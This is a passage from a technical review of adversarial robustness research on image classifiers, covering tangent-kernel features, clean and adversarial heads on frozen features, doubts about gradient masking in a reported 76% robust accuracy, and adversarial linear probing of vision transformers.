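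The second stage has two versions. Linearized training keeps the parent's output f(x; θₜ) and adds a linear correction, ∇θ f(x; θₜ) · (θ − θₜ), while centered training uses the correction alone. A centered model initially outputs zero for every input, so it can inherit what the parent has learned only through the features. The second stage also uses no adversarial examples, so if the centered model is robust, the features must have made that possible. A robust linearized model would be weaker evidence, because its robustness could come from the parent's output.

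A centered head can still reproduce the parent network. For example, the toy network f(x) = a·max(0, bx), with a = 2 and b = 3, has tangent features (3, 2) at x = 1 and (6, 4) at x = 2. A centered head with weights (2, 0) outputs 6 and 12 at these inputs, as the network does. The same is possible in any network with a linear last layer, because the penultimate features are among the tangent features. Linearized training therefore amounts to centered training that starts from the parent's head instead of from zero. Both methods can represent the same functions, so any difference in their robustness depends on which of those functions clean training reaches.

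### How the kernel changes

To track the features, Loo and colleagues computed the tangent kernel on 500 training images over the course of training, averaging the kernels of the different class scores. They measured the distance between two kernel matrices as

S(K₁, K₂) = 1 − Tr(K₁ᵀK₂) / (‖K₁‖ · ‖K₂‖)

where ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This is one minus the cosine similarity of the matrices, so it ignores their overall scale. When the toy network's parameters move from (2, 3) to (2.1, 3.1), for example, every kernel value between the inputs 1 and 2 grows by about 8%, but the distance between the old and new kernels is zero.

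In both clean and adversarial training, the kernel changed quickly at first and was close to its final form within about 30 epochs. The two kinds of training led to different kernels. In a third experiment, Loo and colleagues switched from clean to adversarial images after 50 epochs. The kernel changed again, but much less than it had at the start of training. They suggest that a cleanly trained kernel is therefore closer to an adversarially trained one than to the initial kernel.

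They also searched for images whose tangent features aligned as closely as possible with the top eigenvectors of each kernel. The images for the initial kernel looked like noise. Those for the cleanly trained kernel contained some edges but were mostly uninterpretable, while those for the adversarially trained kernel clearly resembled different classes. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's account of feature purification, though the images alone are weak evidence of how robust a head on these features will be.

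### Robust accuracy of clean heads

The table gives the results at ε = 4/255. In every row but the first, the second stage was centered training on clean images. The ± figures show the variation over three runs.

| Frozen features | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | CIFAR-10, robust accuracy | CIFAR-100, robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary adversarial training) | 81.58 ± 0.63% | 51.77 ± 0.80% | 24.42 ± 0.14% |
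| Initial network | 34.11 ± 1.35% | 0.00% | – |
| After 100 clean epochs | 85.06 ± 0.75% | 41.41 ± 9.75% | 14.16 ± 1.03% |
| After 10 adversarial epochs | 81.73 ± 0.76% | 62.09 ± 1.76% | – |
| After 100 adversarial epochs | 79.65 ± 0.30% | 55.46 ± 1.79% | 27.35 ± 0.41% |

On the final adversarial features, the clean head had about three or four points more robust accuracy than ordinary adversarial training and, on CIFAR-10, about two points less clean accuracy. This is surprising because retraining only the last layer on clean data usually leaves robustness unchanged or reduces it, and the tangent features contain many more fragile coordinates that a clean head could use.

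The best features came from a network trained for only ten epochs. Its robust accuracy was 48.73%, and centered training raised this by 13 points while also raising clean accuracy from 78.33% to 81.73%. Loo and colleagues chose epoch 10 because robustness peaked around there. This choice may slightly inflate the figure, but it is unlikely to explain a gain this large. The researchers conjecture that the kernel is already well aligned with the data by then, but the network has not finished fitting the training images.

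The paper uses this result to propose kernel early-stopping, a training method that takes less compute. The method trains on adversarial examples for a few epochs to learn the features, then finishes with linearized training on clean images.

With cleanly trained features, average robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 41.41%, even though no part of the procedure used adversarial examples. The three runs varied widely, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 was lower but varied much less between runs. The centered model became more robust as clean training of the parent continued, then levelled off once the kernel stopped changing much. Linearized training on the same features produced little or no robustness, apart from a small rise for parents trained for 10 to 15 epochs. Because the two methods can represent the same functions, the features evidently support both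 robust and fragile heads, and the starting point determines which kind clean training produces.

The initial features supported no robustness. This agrees with the theorems that predict fragile heads near a random start, but it is a weak test of them because the head classified only 34% of clean images correctly.

At ε = 8/255 the pattern was similar. Centered training on adversarial features reached a robust accuracy of 49.15 ± 3.49% on CIFAR-10, compared with 35.80 ± 0.76% for ordinary adversarial training. Cleanly trained features gave 32.29 ± 8.36%. But the ordinary training baseline is low compared with Shafahi and colleagues' adversarially trained network, which has a different architecture and kept 45.84% under PGD at the same ε. Loo and colleagues did not tune their training settings, and their network showed robust overfitting, in which continued adversarial training lowers robust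 accuracy on new images. Part of the 13-point gain therefore comes from the baseline's decline by the end of training.

### Testing whether the features must stay frozen

Loo and colleagues tested whether a second stage of ordinary training would produce the same robustness without freezing the features. They took CIFAR-10 networks after ten adversarial epochs and trained them further on clean images with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). They subtracted the parent's output, as in centered training, but let the features change. They also repeated each experiment with the batch normalization averages updating during the second stage.

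| Second stage | Batch normalization averages | Kernel distance from parent | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (parent network) | – | – | 78.33% | 48.73% |
| Centered | Frozen | 0 | 81.73% | 62.09% |
| SGD, learning rate 0.0001 | Frozen | 0.0140 | 82.11% | 44.99% |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01 | Frozen | 0.0290 | 82.21% | 44.39% |
| Centered | Updating | 0.0012 | 30.80% | 19.45% |
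| SGD, learning rate 0.0001 | Updating | 0.0228 | 52.46% | 20.91% |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01 | Updating | 0.0624 | 43.22% | 14.28% |

With the averages frozen, SGD reached about the same clean accuracy as centered training, but its robust accuracy was 17 points lower and below the parent's. Loo and colleagues conclude that only frozen features keep their full robustness.

The distance the kernel moves, however, does not explain the drop in robust accuracy very well. Raising the learning rate a hundredfold doubled that distance but lowered robust accuracy by only 0.6 points. Almost the whole drop occurs between the linear model and the gentlest form of SGD, so some of it may reflect a difference in how well PGD works on linearized and ordinary networks.

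Updating the batch normalization averages made the model worse overall, not just easier to attack. Centered training lost 51 points of clean accuracy and 43 points of robust accuracy, yet its kernel moved less than in any of the SGD runs. Accuracy probably fell this much because the head's millions of weights were fitted to one exact set of features, and small shifts in many features can add up to a large error in the output. The kernel distance can miss such shifts because it compares only the overall pattern of similarities between images.

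### Why the full network is still fragile

If cleanly trained features can support a robust head, the network that learned them might be expected to have one. Loo and colleagues explain why it does not by considering when in training each part of the network's output arose. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the parameters change at the rate

dθ/dt = −Σᵢ ℓ′ᵢ(t) · ∇θ f(xᵢ; θ)

where ℓ′ᵢ(t) is the derivative of the loss on training example i with respect to the network's output. Multiplying by the tangent features at an input x gives the rate at which the output at x changes:

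df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ ℓ′ᵢ(t) · Kₜ(x, xᵢ)

Here Kₜ is the tangent kernel at time t. Adding up these changes over training gives the final output:

f_T(x) = f₀(x) − ∫₀ᵀ Σᵢ ℓ′ᵢ(t) · Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, uses this argument to describe a trained model in terms of a path kernel, which is the tangent kernel integrated over training. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023) gives an exact version for the finite steps used in practice, in which the trained model is a sum of kernel machines, one for each step.

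The final network thus contains contributions from every kernel it has had. Early in training, the kernel supports little robustness, and the predictions are poor, so the loss derivatives are large. By the time the kernel supports more robustness, the network fits the training images so well that the derivatives are close to zero, and the late kernels add very little to the output.

For example, suppose that early training gives an image a margin of 1.0, which an attacker can reduce by 1.5, and that late training adds 0.1, which the attacker can change by at most 0.02. The total margin is 1.1, and the attack lowers it to about −0.4. If a head used the late features alone and scaled their margin up to 1.0, the attacker could reduce it by only 0.2. Centered training creates this second situation by removing the parent's output, which makes the loss derivatives large again, so the late kernel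 has to do all the fitting.

Loo and colleagues checked part of this account by comparing the size of the correction learned in linearized training with the size of the parent's output. The ratio of correction to output peaked for parents trained for about 10 to 15 epochs and was very small for those trained for 30 or more, which confirms that little is left to fit with a late kernel. This is indirect evidence about the original network, because the ratio measures what 100 more epochs of linearized training would add rather than what each epoch of ordinary training contributed.

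### Transferring attacks between models

Adversarial examples made for one model often fool another, particularly when the two rely on similar features. Loo and colleagues used this to test whether centered models rely on the same features as fully trained networks. They made adversarial examples for the standard, linearized and centered models at each stage of training, and applied them to the network that had trained for all 100 epochs. They scored each set by

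τ = (clean accuracy − accuracy on transferred examples) / (clean accuracy − accuracy on the network's own examples)

A score of 1 means that the transferred examples lower a network's accuracy as much as examples made for that network, and 0 means that they don't lower it at all. If a network has 90% accuracy on clean examples, 0% on its own adversarial examples, and 54% on transferred ones, τ is (90 − 54)/90 = 0.4.

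Adversarial examples made for standard and linearized models transferred about equally well, while those made for centered models were far less effective. This supports the view that centered heads use the features differently from the full network. But the examples would also transfer badly if PGD had found only weak ones for centered models, and this test cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

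In clean training, the transfer scores rose sharply over the first 15 epochs and then slowly declined, even though later models were closer in training time to the target. So the final network's weaknesses are more like those of some earlier models than those of the model built on its final kernel, as expected from the path-kernel explanation. With adversarial training, the scores rose more slowly, which suggests that the early kernels contribute less to the final network.

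Adversarial examples made for the initial kernel did not transfer at all. Tsilivis and Kempe, however, had found that for very wide networks in the lazy regime, attacks computed from the infinite-width kernel worked as well as attacks on the networks themselves. One would expect this difference if a ResNet-18 moves far from its initial kernel during training and a lazy network does not. It also gives reason to doubt that proofs about the initial kernel describe the adversarial examples of practical networks.

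### What other kernel studies confirmed or changed

In concurrent work, Tsilivis and Kempe tracked the kernel of a six-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and also found that it changed rapidly and then settled. Under adversarial training, the kernel rotated further, stopped changing sooner, and ended orders of magnitude smaller than under clean training. When they linearized the network after 25 or 50 epochs and continued adversarially training the linear model, training remained stable but made little further progress. The gap between clean and robust accuracy was larger when they linearized earlier.

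They used a fixed learning rate for all 200 epochs, which matters because the kernel can change when the learning rate drops. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel*, trained a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs and divided the learning rate by ten at epochs 100 and 150, a common schedule for adversarial training. The kernel settled after about ten epochs and barely changed until epoch 100, when the learning rate dropped and the kernel changed sharply. A kernel that has stopped changing may therefore have settled only for the current learning rate, and features frozen at that point may differ from those the network would have ended with.

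Li and colleagues also report that clean training and several forms of adversarial training reached almost the same kernel in the first phase, and that the kernels diverged after the learning rate dropped. But Loo and colleagues had found a distinct adversarial kernel within the first 100 epochs. Both groups used the same distance measure, but a small distance doesn't guarantee similar robustness. In Loo and colleagues' SGD test, a distance of only 0.0140 accompanied the drop from 62.09% to 44.99%.

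The studies also disagree about which kernel properties are associated with robustness. Loo and colleagues found that adversarial kernels had a higher effective rank, a measure that is 1 when a single eigenvalue dominates and equals the number of images when all eigenvalues are the same. Li and colleagues saw the same difference before epoch 100, but after the learning rate dropped, clean training and standard adversarial training gave similar ranks. They conclude that effective rank does not indicate robustness. Tsilivis and Kempe found that adversarial training concentrates the kernel more heavily on its 20 largest eigenvalues. This can happen even when the effective rank is higher, because their measure squares the eigenvalues and so gives almost no weight to the many small ones that can raise the effective rank.

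The idea that the largest eigenvalues correspond to robust features has better support. *Robust Feature Inference* (2023) proves a version of this for the eigenfeatures that Tsilivis and Kempe had studied experimentally.

If early kernels are similar whatever the training method, adversarial examples may be unnecessary at the start. Li and colleagues tested this by training on clean images first and then switching to TE, a form of adversarial training that avoids robust overfitting. All parameters remained trainable throughout. The results for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 were:

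| Clean epochs before the switch | Training time | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18,000 s | 81.93% | 55.17% | 50.50% |
| 100 | 11,500 s | 81.23% | 54.16% | 49.02% |
| 140 | 8,900 s | 81.43% | 52.82% | 47.20% |
| 160 | 7,600 s | 78.27% | 49.60% | 43.22% |

Replacing the first 100 epochs with clean training lowered robust accuracy under AutoAttack by only 1.5 points. Kernel early-stopping reverses the order, training on adversarial examples first and clean images afterwards. The two methods are compatible because Li and colleagues let the adversarial stage change the features, while Loo and colleagues freeze features that adversarial examples have already shaped. Li and colleagues report that an adversarial epoch takes 90 seconds and a clean one 25. If linearized training takes twice as long as clean training, ten adversarial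 epochs and 100 linearized ones would take about 5,900 seconds, against 9,000 for 100 adversarial epochs. The best clean head that Loo and colleagues report for a centered model reached 49.15% under PGD, which is lower than the table's figure for TE at the same ε and with the same architecture.

Existing theory does not yet fully explain these experiments. Fu and Wang (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs*, prove that very wide networks also behave like linear models on their initial tangent features during adversarial training. With squared loss, adversarial training adds a matrix to the formula for the network's output over time. The effect of this matrix fades as training continues, so the network eventually approaches the one that clean training would have produced, which would explain robust overfitting. To make the analysis tractable, they limit the attack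 by its learning rate instead of by a fixed ε. Their kernel also stays at its initial value, so the proof cannot explain why a kernel learned over ten adversarial epochs supports a more robust clean head than one learned over 100. In 2026, Hou and colleagues still list kernels that evolve during training as future work.

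## Adversarial training on a standard network's frozen tangent features

Loo and colleagues also trained the head on adversarial examples. They kept the two-stage design, with a ResNet-18 as the parent and centered training on its frozen tangent features in the second stage. The most robust model in the paper came from a parent trained only on clean images. At ε = 4/255 on CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained head on that parent's features reached 76.15% robust accuracy under PGD, 24 points above ordinary adversarial training.

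### Results on three sets of features

The table compares clean and adversarial heads on the same features. The ± figures show the variation over three runs.

| Frozen features | Robust accuracy, clean head | Clean accuracy, adversarial head | Robust accuracy, adversarial head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial network | 0.00% | 10.46 ± 0.66% | 6.27 ± 4.45% |
| After 100 clean epochs | 41.41 ± 9.75% | 84.85 ± 0.65% | 76.15 ± 1.91% |
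| After 100 adversarial epochs | 55.46 ± 1.79% | 81.23 ± 0.57% | 57.50 ± 1.56% |

Adversarial training on the initial features failed to learn the task. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a model that gives the same answer for every image has 10% accuracy under any attack. This head's accuracy under attack was lower. Setting every weight to zero would have given a worst-case loss of ln 10, about 2.3. If no head on these features can achieve a much lower loss, training ends with weights close to zero and class scores so similar that a small perturbation can reorder them. That would explain why clean accuracy was near chance and robust accuracy was below it.

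The other two rows show a strange interaction between feature training and head training. Adversarial head training added 35 points of robust accuracy on the cleanly trained features but only 2 on the adversarially trained ones. The adversarially trained features were therefore 14 points better than the cleanly trained ones with clean heads, but 19 points worse with adversarial heads.

Similarly, on CIFAR-100, training the head adversarially helped little on adversarially trained features, but on cleanly trained features it beat every other method in the paper. Its robust accuracy there was therefore above the 27.35% that a clean head had reached on adversarially trained features. Loo and colleagues report that the findings also hold at ε = 8/255. If the methods rank in the same order on CIFAR-10 at that ε, the best head's robust accuracy would be above 49.15%.

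A robust accuracy of 76% at ε = 4/255 is not implausible. The best CIFAR-10 model of Huang and colleagues, which was trained on far more data, keeps 72% even at 8/255. The attack's small effect is more surprising. PGD fooled the best frozen-feature model on only 10% of the images the model had classified correctly, compared with 37% for ordinary adversarial training of the same architecture. Adversarial head training also barely reduced clean accuracy, which was 85.06% with the clean head.

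The 76% is also far higher than the 0% that Addepalli and colleagues got from an adversarially trained head on a standard network's penultimate features for CIFAR-100. If the 76% is real, the gradients of the earlier layers must contain much robust information that the last layer alone cannot use.

### Two proposed explanations

Loo and colleagues say they have no clear explanation for the gain, but offer two speculative ones. One comes from earlier arguments that a model becomes more robust if it fits the global structure of the data before the local structure. Clean training in the first stage would find features that predict the class, and adversarial training in the second would adjust the model's behaviour in the small region around each image.

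Training on clean images first does not seem to be enough. Li and colleagues did so but left every parameter trainable, and their network was slightly less robust than one trained adversarially throughout. If the global-before-local account is right, freezing the features must therefore also matter, perhaps because adversarial training would otherwise overwrite what clean training had learned.

The other conjecture is that freezing the features may make training more stable, because training then changes only the linear weights. In adversarial training of a full network, the features and the head change together, and the attack changes in response to both. But the adversarially trained features were frozen too, and their gain was only two points. Better clean accuracy doesn't explain the difference between the two sets of features either, since the adversarial heads differed by only 3.6 points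 in clean accuracy but by 18.7 points in robust accuracy.

Part of this result may come from using adversarially trained features from epoch 100. Clean heads had done better on those from epoch 10, reaching 62.09%, possibly because late adversarial training fits the features too closely to the training images. It would be fairer to compare the adversarial head on cleanly trained features with one on the epoch-10 features.

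Tsilivis and Kempe's linearization experiment bears on the stability conjecture. Earlier work on clean training had found that a network linearized after a few epochs often performs almost as well as one trained normally, and they tested whether this also holds with adversarial examples. They linearized their six-layer CIFAR-10 network after 0, 25 or 50 epochs of adversarial training, then continued adversarial training on the linear model, attacking that model and not the original network. They used 20-step PGD attacks at ε = 8/255 and no data augmentation.

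Training remained stable but stagnated, while the full network kept improving, so stability alone did not produce a more robust model. The stagnation also suggests that the small kernel changes late in adversarial training still matter.

Tsilivis and Kempe's experiment doesn't contradict the 76.15%, because it differs in the two ways most likely to matter. Their parent networks were trained on adversarial examples, so the closest comparison is the two-point gain in the table's last row. They also keep the parent's output in the linearized model, which can leave little for the linear correction to learn. A direct replication would adversarially train a centered head on a cleanly trained version of their network.

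### How closely the experiment matches fixed-feature theory

Most theory of adversarial training assumes either a linear classifier or a network whose kernel never changes. Loo and colleagues say such analyses have had little practical use, because a network must usually move far from its initial linear approximation to become accurate. They propose the learned kernel as a middle ground, where "many of the fixed-feature assumptions" hold and performance is still high. How useful this is depends on which assumptions a given theorem requires.

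The features are exactly fixed because the model is linear by construction. Each class score has its own tangent features, but all the scores share one weight vector, θ − θₜ. Every score is linear in those weights, so the outer problem is still convex, as the theory assumes.

The features depend on the training data because the parent learned them from the same images that the head trains on. Wang and colleagues consider inputs chosen before the network's random weights are drawn, and their proof also uses the known distribution of those weights. Neither condition holds for a kernel after 100 epochs of training. The features of the training images may align with their labels better than the features of new images do, so a bound that treats the feature map as independent of the training set could badly underestimate the loss on new images. An experimenter could restore independence by training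 the parent on half of the images and the head on the other half.

This dependence does not bias the accuracies in the table, because neither stage was fitted to the test images. It matters only for theorems that predict test performance from training performance.

The experiment also solves the inner maximization only approximately. The model is linear in its features but highly nonlinear in the pixels, so the dual-norm formula does not apply, and any guarantee for the head depends on how close PGD comes to finding the worst case.

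The attacker perturbs the input, as in the usual definition of robustness. In the theory of linear classifiers, the input coordinates are the features, so limiting the change to the pixels also limits the change to the head's input. But with tangent features, a small change to the pixels can move millions of features by amounts that no simple formula describes.

The learned kernel is therefore a good setting for studying the outer problem of adversarial training, but it doesn't make the inner problem easier to study. The evidence that it combines simple theory with high performance depends on PGD having found the adversarial examples that matter.

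### Reasons to doubt the 76%

Loo and colleagues acknowledge that PGD is unproven against linearized and centered models. This is a greater concern for adversarially trained heads than for clean ones, because adversarial training can lower the loss either by removing adversarial examples or merely by making them harder for PGD to find.

The jumps in tangent features, which occur where a hidden unit switches on or off, offer one way for this to happen. Take the network

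f(x) = a·max(0, bx + c) + e

with a = 2, b = 1 and c = e = 0. Its tangent features with respect to (a, b, c, e) are (x, 2x, 2, 1) when x is positive and (0, 0, 0, 1) when x is negative. A head with weights (1, 0, −1, 0.5) then gives a score of x − 1.5 to positive inputs and 0.5 to negative ones.

Suppose the correct class has a negative score and the attacker can move x from 0.3 by up to 0.5. The score starts at −1.2 with slope 1, so a gradient attack moves right to x = 0.8 and fails because the score there is still negative, at −0.7. Moving slightly more than 0.3 to the left would have raised the score to 0.5 and changed the prediction. If training uses only the examples this attack finds, it never penalizes the error on the left.

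In this example, a random start would land to the left of the jump one time in five, but an image has thousands of coordinates, and the successful region may be a tiny part of the ball. In a large network, each jump may also be too small to matter. The example shows that a frozen-feature model can mislead PGD in a way that an ordinary network cannot, but not that the ResNet-18 head does so.

In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) show how large such an error can be in another partly frozen model. They froze a complete image classifier, the backbone, and placed a small trainable network in front of it. This front end was a convolutional denoiser with a skip connection, so its output was the image plus a learned correction. They trained only the front end on PGD examples, for at most one epoch and with a learning rate of around 10⁻⁶,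 and stopped the backbone's batch normalization layers from updating. The front end barely changed the images, and clean accuracy stayed the same.

They attacked these models at ε = 8/255, or 4/255 on ImageNet. PGD ran for 50 steps with five restarts. The last column shows an attack that computes gradients as though the front end were absent but tests the resulting images on the whole model. The results for cleanly trained ResNet-18 backbones were:

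| Dataset | No attack | PGD | AutoAttack's gradient attacks | Square Attack | PGD with the front end bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91% | 88% | 75% | 1% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 68% | 65% | 48% | 2% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 70% | 68% | 28% | 2% | 0% |

The models had no real robustness, yet PGD lowered their accuracy by only two or three points. Boytsov and colleagues found this remarkable because the front end contained none of the components that usually cause gradient masking. The result was easy to reproduce, and their method worked on every dataset and type of model they tried. Low variation between runs and a similar pattern on CIFAR-100 are therefore weak evidence that the 76.15% is real, since masked models can be just as consistent.

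Like the best model of Loo and colleagues, the front-end models rely mostly on a frozen network trained on clean images. In both, adversarial training adjusts only the added part, clean accuracy hardly changes, and PGD does little damage. But a front end sits between the pixels and the backbone, where it can distort every gradient on its way back to the image, while a linear head comes after the features. The similarities are a reason to test the head with other attacks, but we cannot infer the results from them.

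Other defences show that PGD can greatly overstate robustness. In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes (2022) tested 11 published defences on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Nine were 1 to 8 points less accurate under AutoAttack than under 25-step PGD. For the other two, the gap was much larger: Adversarial Interpolation fell from 73.5% to 39%, and Feature Scatter from 67.5% to 39%. Doubling ε had lowered the PGD accuracy of these two by only 3.5 and 6 points, compared with 26 to 34 points for the other nine.

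In the same study, one network trained on single-step attacks kept 73% accuracy against a single-step attack but 0% against PGD. Adversarial training can evidently make a model resist the attack used in training without making it robust. This is much harder to do with PGD than with a single-step attack, but it happened with the front-end models.

### Tests that would settle the question

Every successful attack within the same ε lowers the upper bound on robust accuracy, however the attacker found it. If the 76.15% is an overestimate, a single suitable attack would be enough to show it. If the figure is accurate, several different attacks should all fail to lower it much. Experience with other models shows what each test can miss:

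| Test | Sign of an overestimate | Case where the test fell short |
|---|---|---|
| PGD with more steps and restarts | Accuracy keeps falling as the attack gets longer | A front-end model kept 88% after 50 steps and five restarts |
| Larger ε, up to the full pixel range | Accuracy falls slowly or never reaches zero | Feature Scatter reached 0% under unlimited PGD despite its inflated score at 8/255 |
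| Attack without gradients | It beats PGD | One such attack left Adversarial Interpolation at 73%, against 39% under AutoAttack |
| Full AutoAttack | It gives a much lower score than PGD | A front-end model kept 41%, against 15% under transferred examples |
| Examples transferred from the parent | They beat PGD | They may fail if the two models have different weaknesses |

Measuring accuracy as ε grows takes little compute, and the result is easy to interpret. With no limit on the perturbation, an attacker can turn any image into one from another class, so a working attack must reduce accuracy to 0%. Boytsov and colleagues found that ordinary adversarially trained models lost accuracy quickly as ε grew, while the accuracy of front-end models declined slowly and stayed above 0% even at ε = 1, where every pixel can take any value.

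A gradient-free attack avoids the jumps because it compares the model's scores on different images. Square Attack changes random patches of the image and keeps the changes that help the attack. Boytsov and colleagues also used a version of PGD that estimates the gradient by changing groups of pixels by a finite amount and measuring the effect. On a normal, adversarially trained ResNet-18, this version was weaker than standard PGD, leaving 53% accuracy instead of 42%. If it were stronger than standard PGD on a tangent-feature head, that would be good evidence of gradient masking.

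AutoAttack includes Square Attack and would expose many such failures, but withstanding all of its attacks does not prove that a model is robust. Boytsov and colleagues put a front end before a backbone adversarially trained at ε = 2/255. The combined model had 95.2% clean accuracy and 92.4% robust accuracy under AutoAttack's three gradient attacks. Adding Square Attack lowered robust accuracy to 41.0%, and adversarial examples made for the backbone alone lowered it to 15.2%.

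The equivalent test here would be to generate adversarial examples for the cleanly trained parent and apply them to the head on the parent's tangent features. Strong examples are easy to find because the parent is continuous and has no robustness. This test would not depend on the centered model's gradients, unlike the earlier transfer test, which used examples made for centered models.

However, weak transfer from the parent would not prove that the head is robust. A model with a front end has nearly the same weaknesses as its backbone because the front end barely changes the image, but centered training removes the parent's output and may produce quite a different function. It would therefore help to add an attack designed for tangent features. The attack could replace each sudden jump with a smooth ramp when computing gradients, then test the resulting images on the real model. In the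 one-dimensional example, the gradient from a wide enough ramp would show that the score rises to the left.

Loo and colleagues released their code, so other researchers could run these tests. No rerun of the experiment with stronger attacks appears to have been published, and the paper's public record lists only the original version from October 2022. The 76.15% is therefore best treated as an upper bound, and the true figure may be far lower. A score near zero under stronger attacks would be consistent with the failure of adversarial heads on a standard network's penultimate features. If most of the 76% remained, it would mean that clean training produces robust features throughout the network that the last layer does not use.

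## Adversarial linear probing of pretrained vision transformers

Adversarial training does very little for a head on a standard network's penultimate features. Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* with two large vision transformers, ViT-B and Swin-B. These networks cut an image into patches and pass them through layers that combine information across patches, using a mechanism called attention.

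For each architecture, they took one network pretrained on unmodified ImageNet photographs and one pretrained adversarially at ε = 4/255. They trained heads for CIFAR-10 and for Caltech256, a collection of photographs in 257 classes, using seven-step PGD for training and ten-step PGD for testing, both at ε = 8/255. The attacker perturbs CIFAR-10 images before the model enlarges them, so it has less freedom than in the tests of Nern and colleagues, where it perturbed the enlarged images.

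### Standard and robust features compared

The table gives the robust accuracy of linear heads on frozen features.

| Network and dataset | Standard features, adversarial head | Robust features, clean head | Robust features, adversarial head |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | 0.21% | 19.87% | 35.81% |
| ViT-B, Caltech256 | 0.50% | 32.72% | 48.22% |
| Swin-B, CIFAR-10 | 1.62% | 21.91% | 37.30% |
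| Swin-B, Caltech256 | 0.60% | 47.10% | 54.47% |

No adversarially trained head reached 2% on standard features. On robust features, the average over the two datasets was 42.02% for ViT-B and 45.89% for Swin-B.

The near-zero scores are more certain than the high ones, because PGD can only overstate robustness. Poor training of the head is unlikely to have caused these low scores, since the outer problem is convex. The main cause must be the penultimate features.

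A larger pretraining set didn't help. Hua and colleagues used a CLIP model trained on about two billion image-caption pairs. An adversarially trained linear head on its frozen ViT features had a robust accuracy of 0.00% on CIFAR-10 and 0.54% on Caltech256. When they adversarially trained every parameter, starting from CLIP also gave lower robust accuracy than starting from the standard ImageNet network, with 45.26% against 50.45% on CIFAR-10 and 5.29% against 25.91% on Caltech256.

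Four other methods train a small number of parameters inside the network together with the head. Adapters insert small layers, LoRA adds a compact correction to the attention weights, bias tuning changes only the constant terms, and visual prompt tuning adds trainable vectors to the input of each layer. Starting from the standard Swin-B, these methods reached between 33% and 48% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but none exceeded 20% on Caltech256.

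Some of the models that failed on Caltech256 seem not to have learned the task at all. LoRA on the standard Swin-B classified only 0.29% of clean images correctly. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) studied this problem for fine-tuning of all parameters in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*. They found that training at the full ε from the start delays learning of the new task, sometimes by more than half of the training run. They instead train on clean images for 12 epochs, raise ε steadily until epoch 37, and hold it at its target until epoch 50. With a CLIP transformer on Caltech256 at ε = 8/255, this schedule raised robust accuracy from 7.29% to 33.70%.

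Robust pretraining is therefore less essential for full fine-tuning than the results of Hua and colleagues suggest, though it still helps. With the same schedule and dataset, a standard convolutional network reached 41.82% and a robust one 48.93%. The schedule probably would not help a linear head, however. It works by leading training to a better minimum, but training a linear head is a convex problem, so every local minimum is already global.

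### How much of the robustness the head adds

Hua and colleagues divide a fine-tuned model's robustness into the part inherited from pretraining, measured as robust accuracy after clean fine-tuning, and the part added by using adversarial examples. For Swin-B on Caltech256, a head trained on clean images reached 47.10% robust accuracy and one trained on adversarial examples reached 54.47%, so adversarial training added 7.37 points, or about 13% of the total. When the whole network was fine-tuned, robust accuracy was 0.16% with clean images and 49.13% with adversarial examples, so adversarial training added nearly all of it.

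The 13% figure comes from the row that best supports the claim that linear probing inherits its robustness. In the other three rows, adversarial head training added 15 to 16 points, or 32% to 45% of the total, so the inherited part was still larger.

The two parts are not independent, since the same adversarial training produced almost no robustness on standard features. On robust features, it helps the head make better use of the robust information already there. A head trained on clean images gives up some of that information for clean accuracy, as Carletti and colleagues had found. Here the clean heads were 3 to 6 points more accurate on clean images than the adversarially trained ones.

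Inherited robustness also depends on the ε used in pretraining. On Stanford Dogs (120 breeds), the adversarial linear head on Swin-B withstood AutoAttack on 73.5% of images at ε = 4/255, the pretraining value, which was better than any other method that started with a random head. At ε = 8/255 it withstood only 30.9%, less than all four methods that tune a few internal parameters.

Ten-step PGD overestimates the robustness of the linear heads more than that of fully fine-tuned models. On CIFAR-10, switching to AutoAttack lowered the Swin-B head's robust accuracy from 37.30% to 26.6%, but lowered that of full adversarial fine-tuning only from 59.12% to 54.9%. The averages of 42.02% and 45.89% are therefore probably several points too high, but this error is far too small to explain the contrast with standard features.

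### When a linear head is enough

Even under PGD, freezing the robust features was better on only some datasets. The next table compares three kinds of adversarial training on the robust Swin-B. The last column shows robust linear initialization, explained below.

| Dataset | Linear head only | All parameters, random head at start | All parameters, robust linear initialization |
|---|---|---|---|
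| CIFAR-10 | 37.30% | 59.12% | 60.85% |
| CIFAR-100 | 25.46% | 35.62% | 37.38% |
| Caltech256 | 54.47% | 49.13% | 55.42% |
| CUB-200 (bird species) | 24.56% | 31.55% | 32.03% |
| Stanford Dogs | 45.45% | 24.79% | 45.57% |

Clean training can help to predict which choice will win. For each dataset, Hua and colleagues computed how far the accuracy of a clean linear probe falls short of clean full fine-tuning, as a fraction of the latter:

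(accuracy of linear probe − accuracy of full fine-tuning) / accuracy of full fine-tuning

They computed the same ratio for robust accuracy after adversarial training. On Caltech256, the clean probe was 3% worse than full fine-tuning in relative terms, and the adversarial probe was 11% better. On CIFAR-10, the clean probe was 8% worse and the adversarial probe 37% worse. Across 51 models and five datasets, the two ratios had a correlation of 0.896. This correlation is weaker evidence than it seems because they paired every linear probe with every fully fine-tuned model on the same dataset, so many data points share a model.

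Their explanation is that a linear head inherits robustness if the frozen features already suit the new task. Stanford Dogs is an extreme case, since its photographs come from ImageNet. The network's adversarial pretraining probably included many of the test images, so the 45.45% is a poor guide to how well robustness transfers to new photographs.

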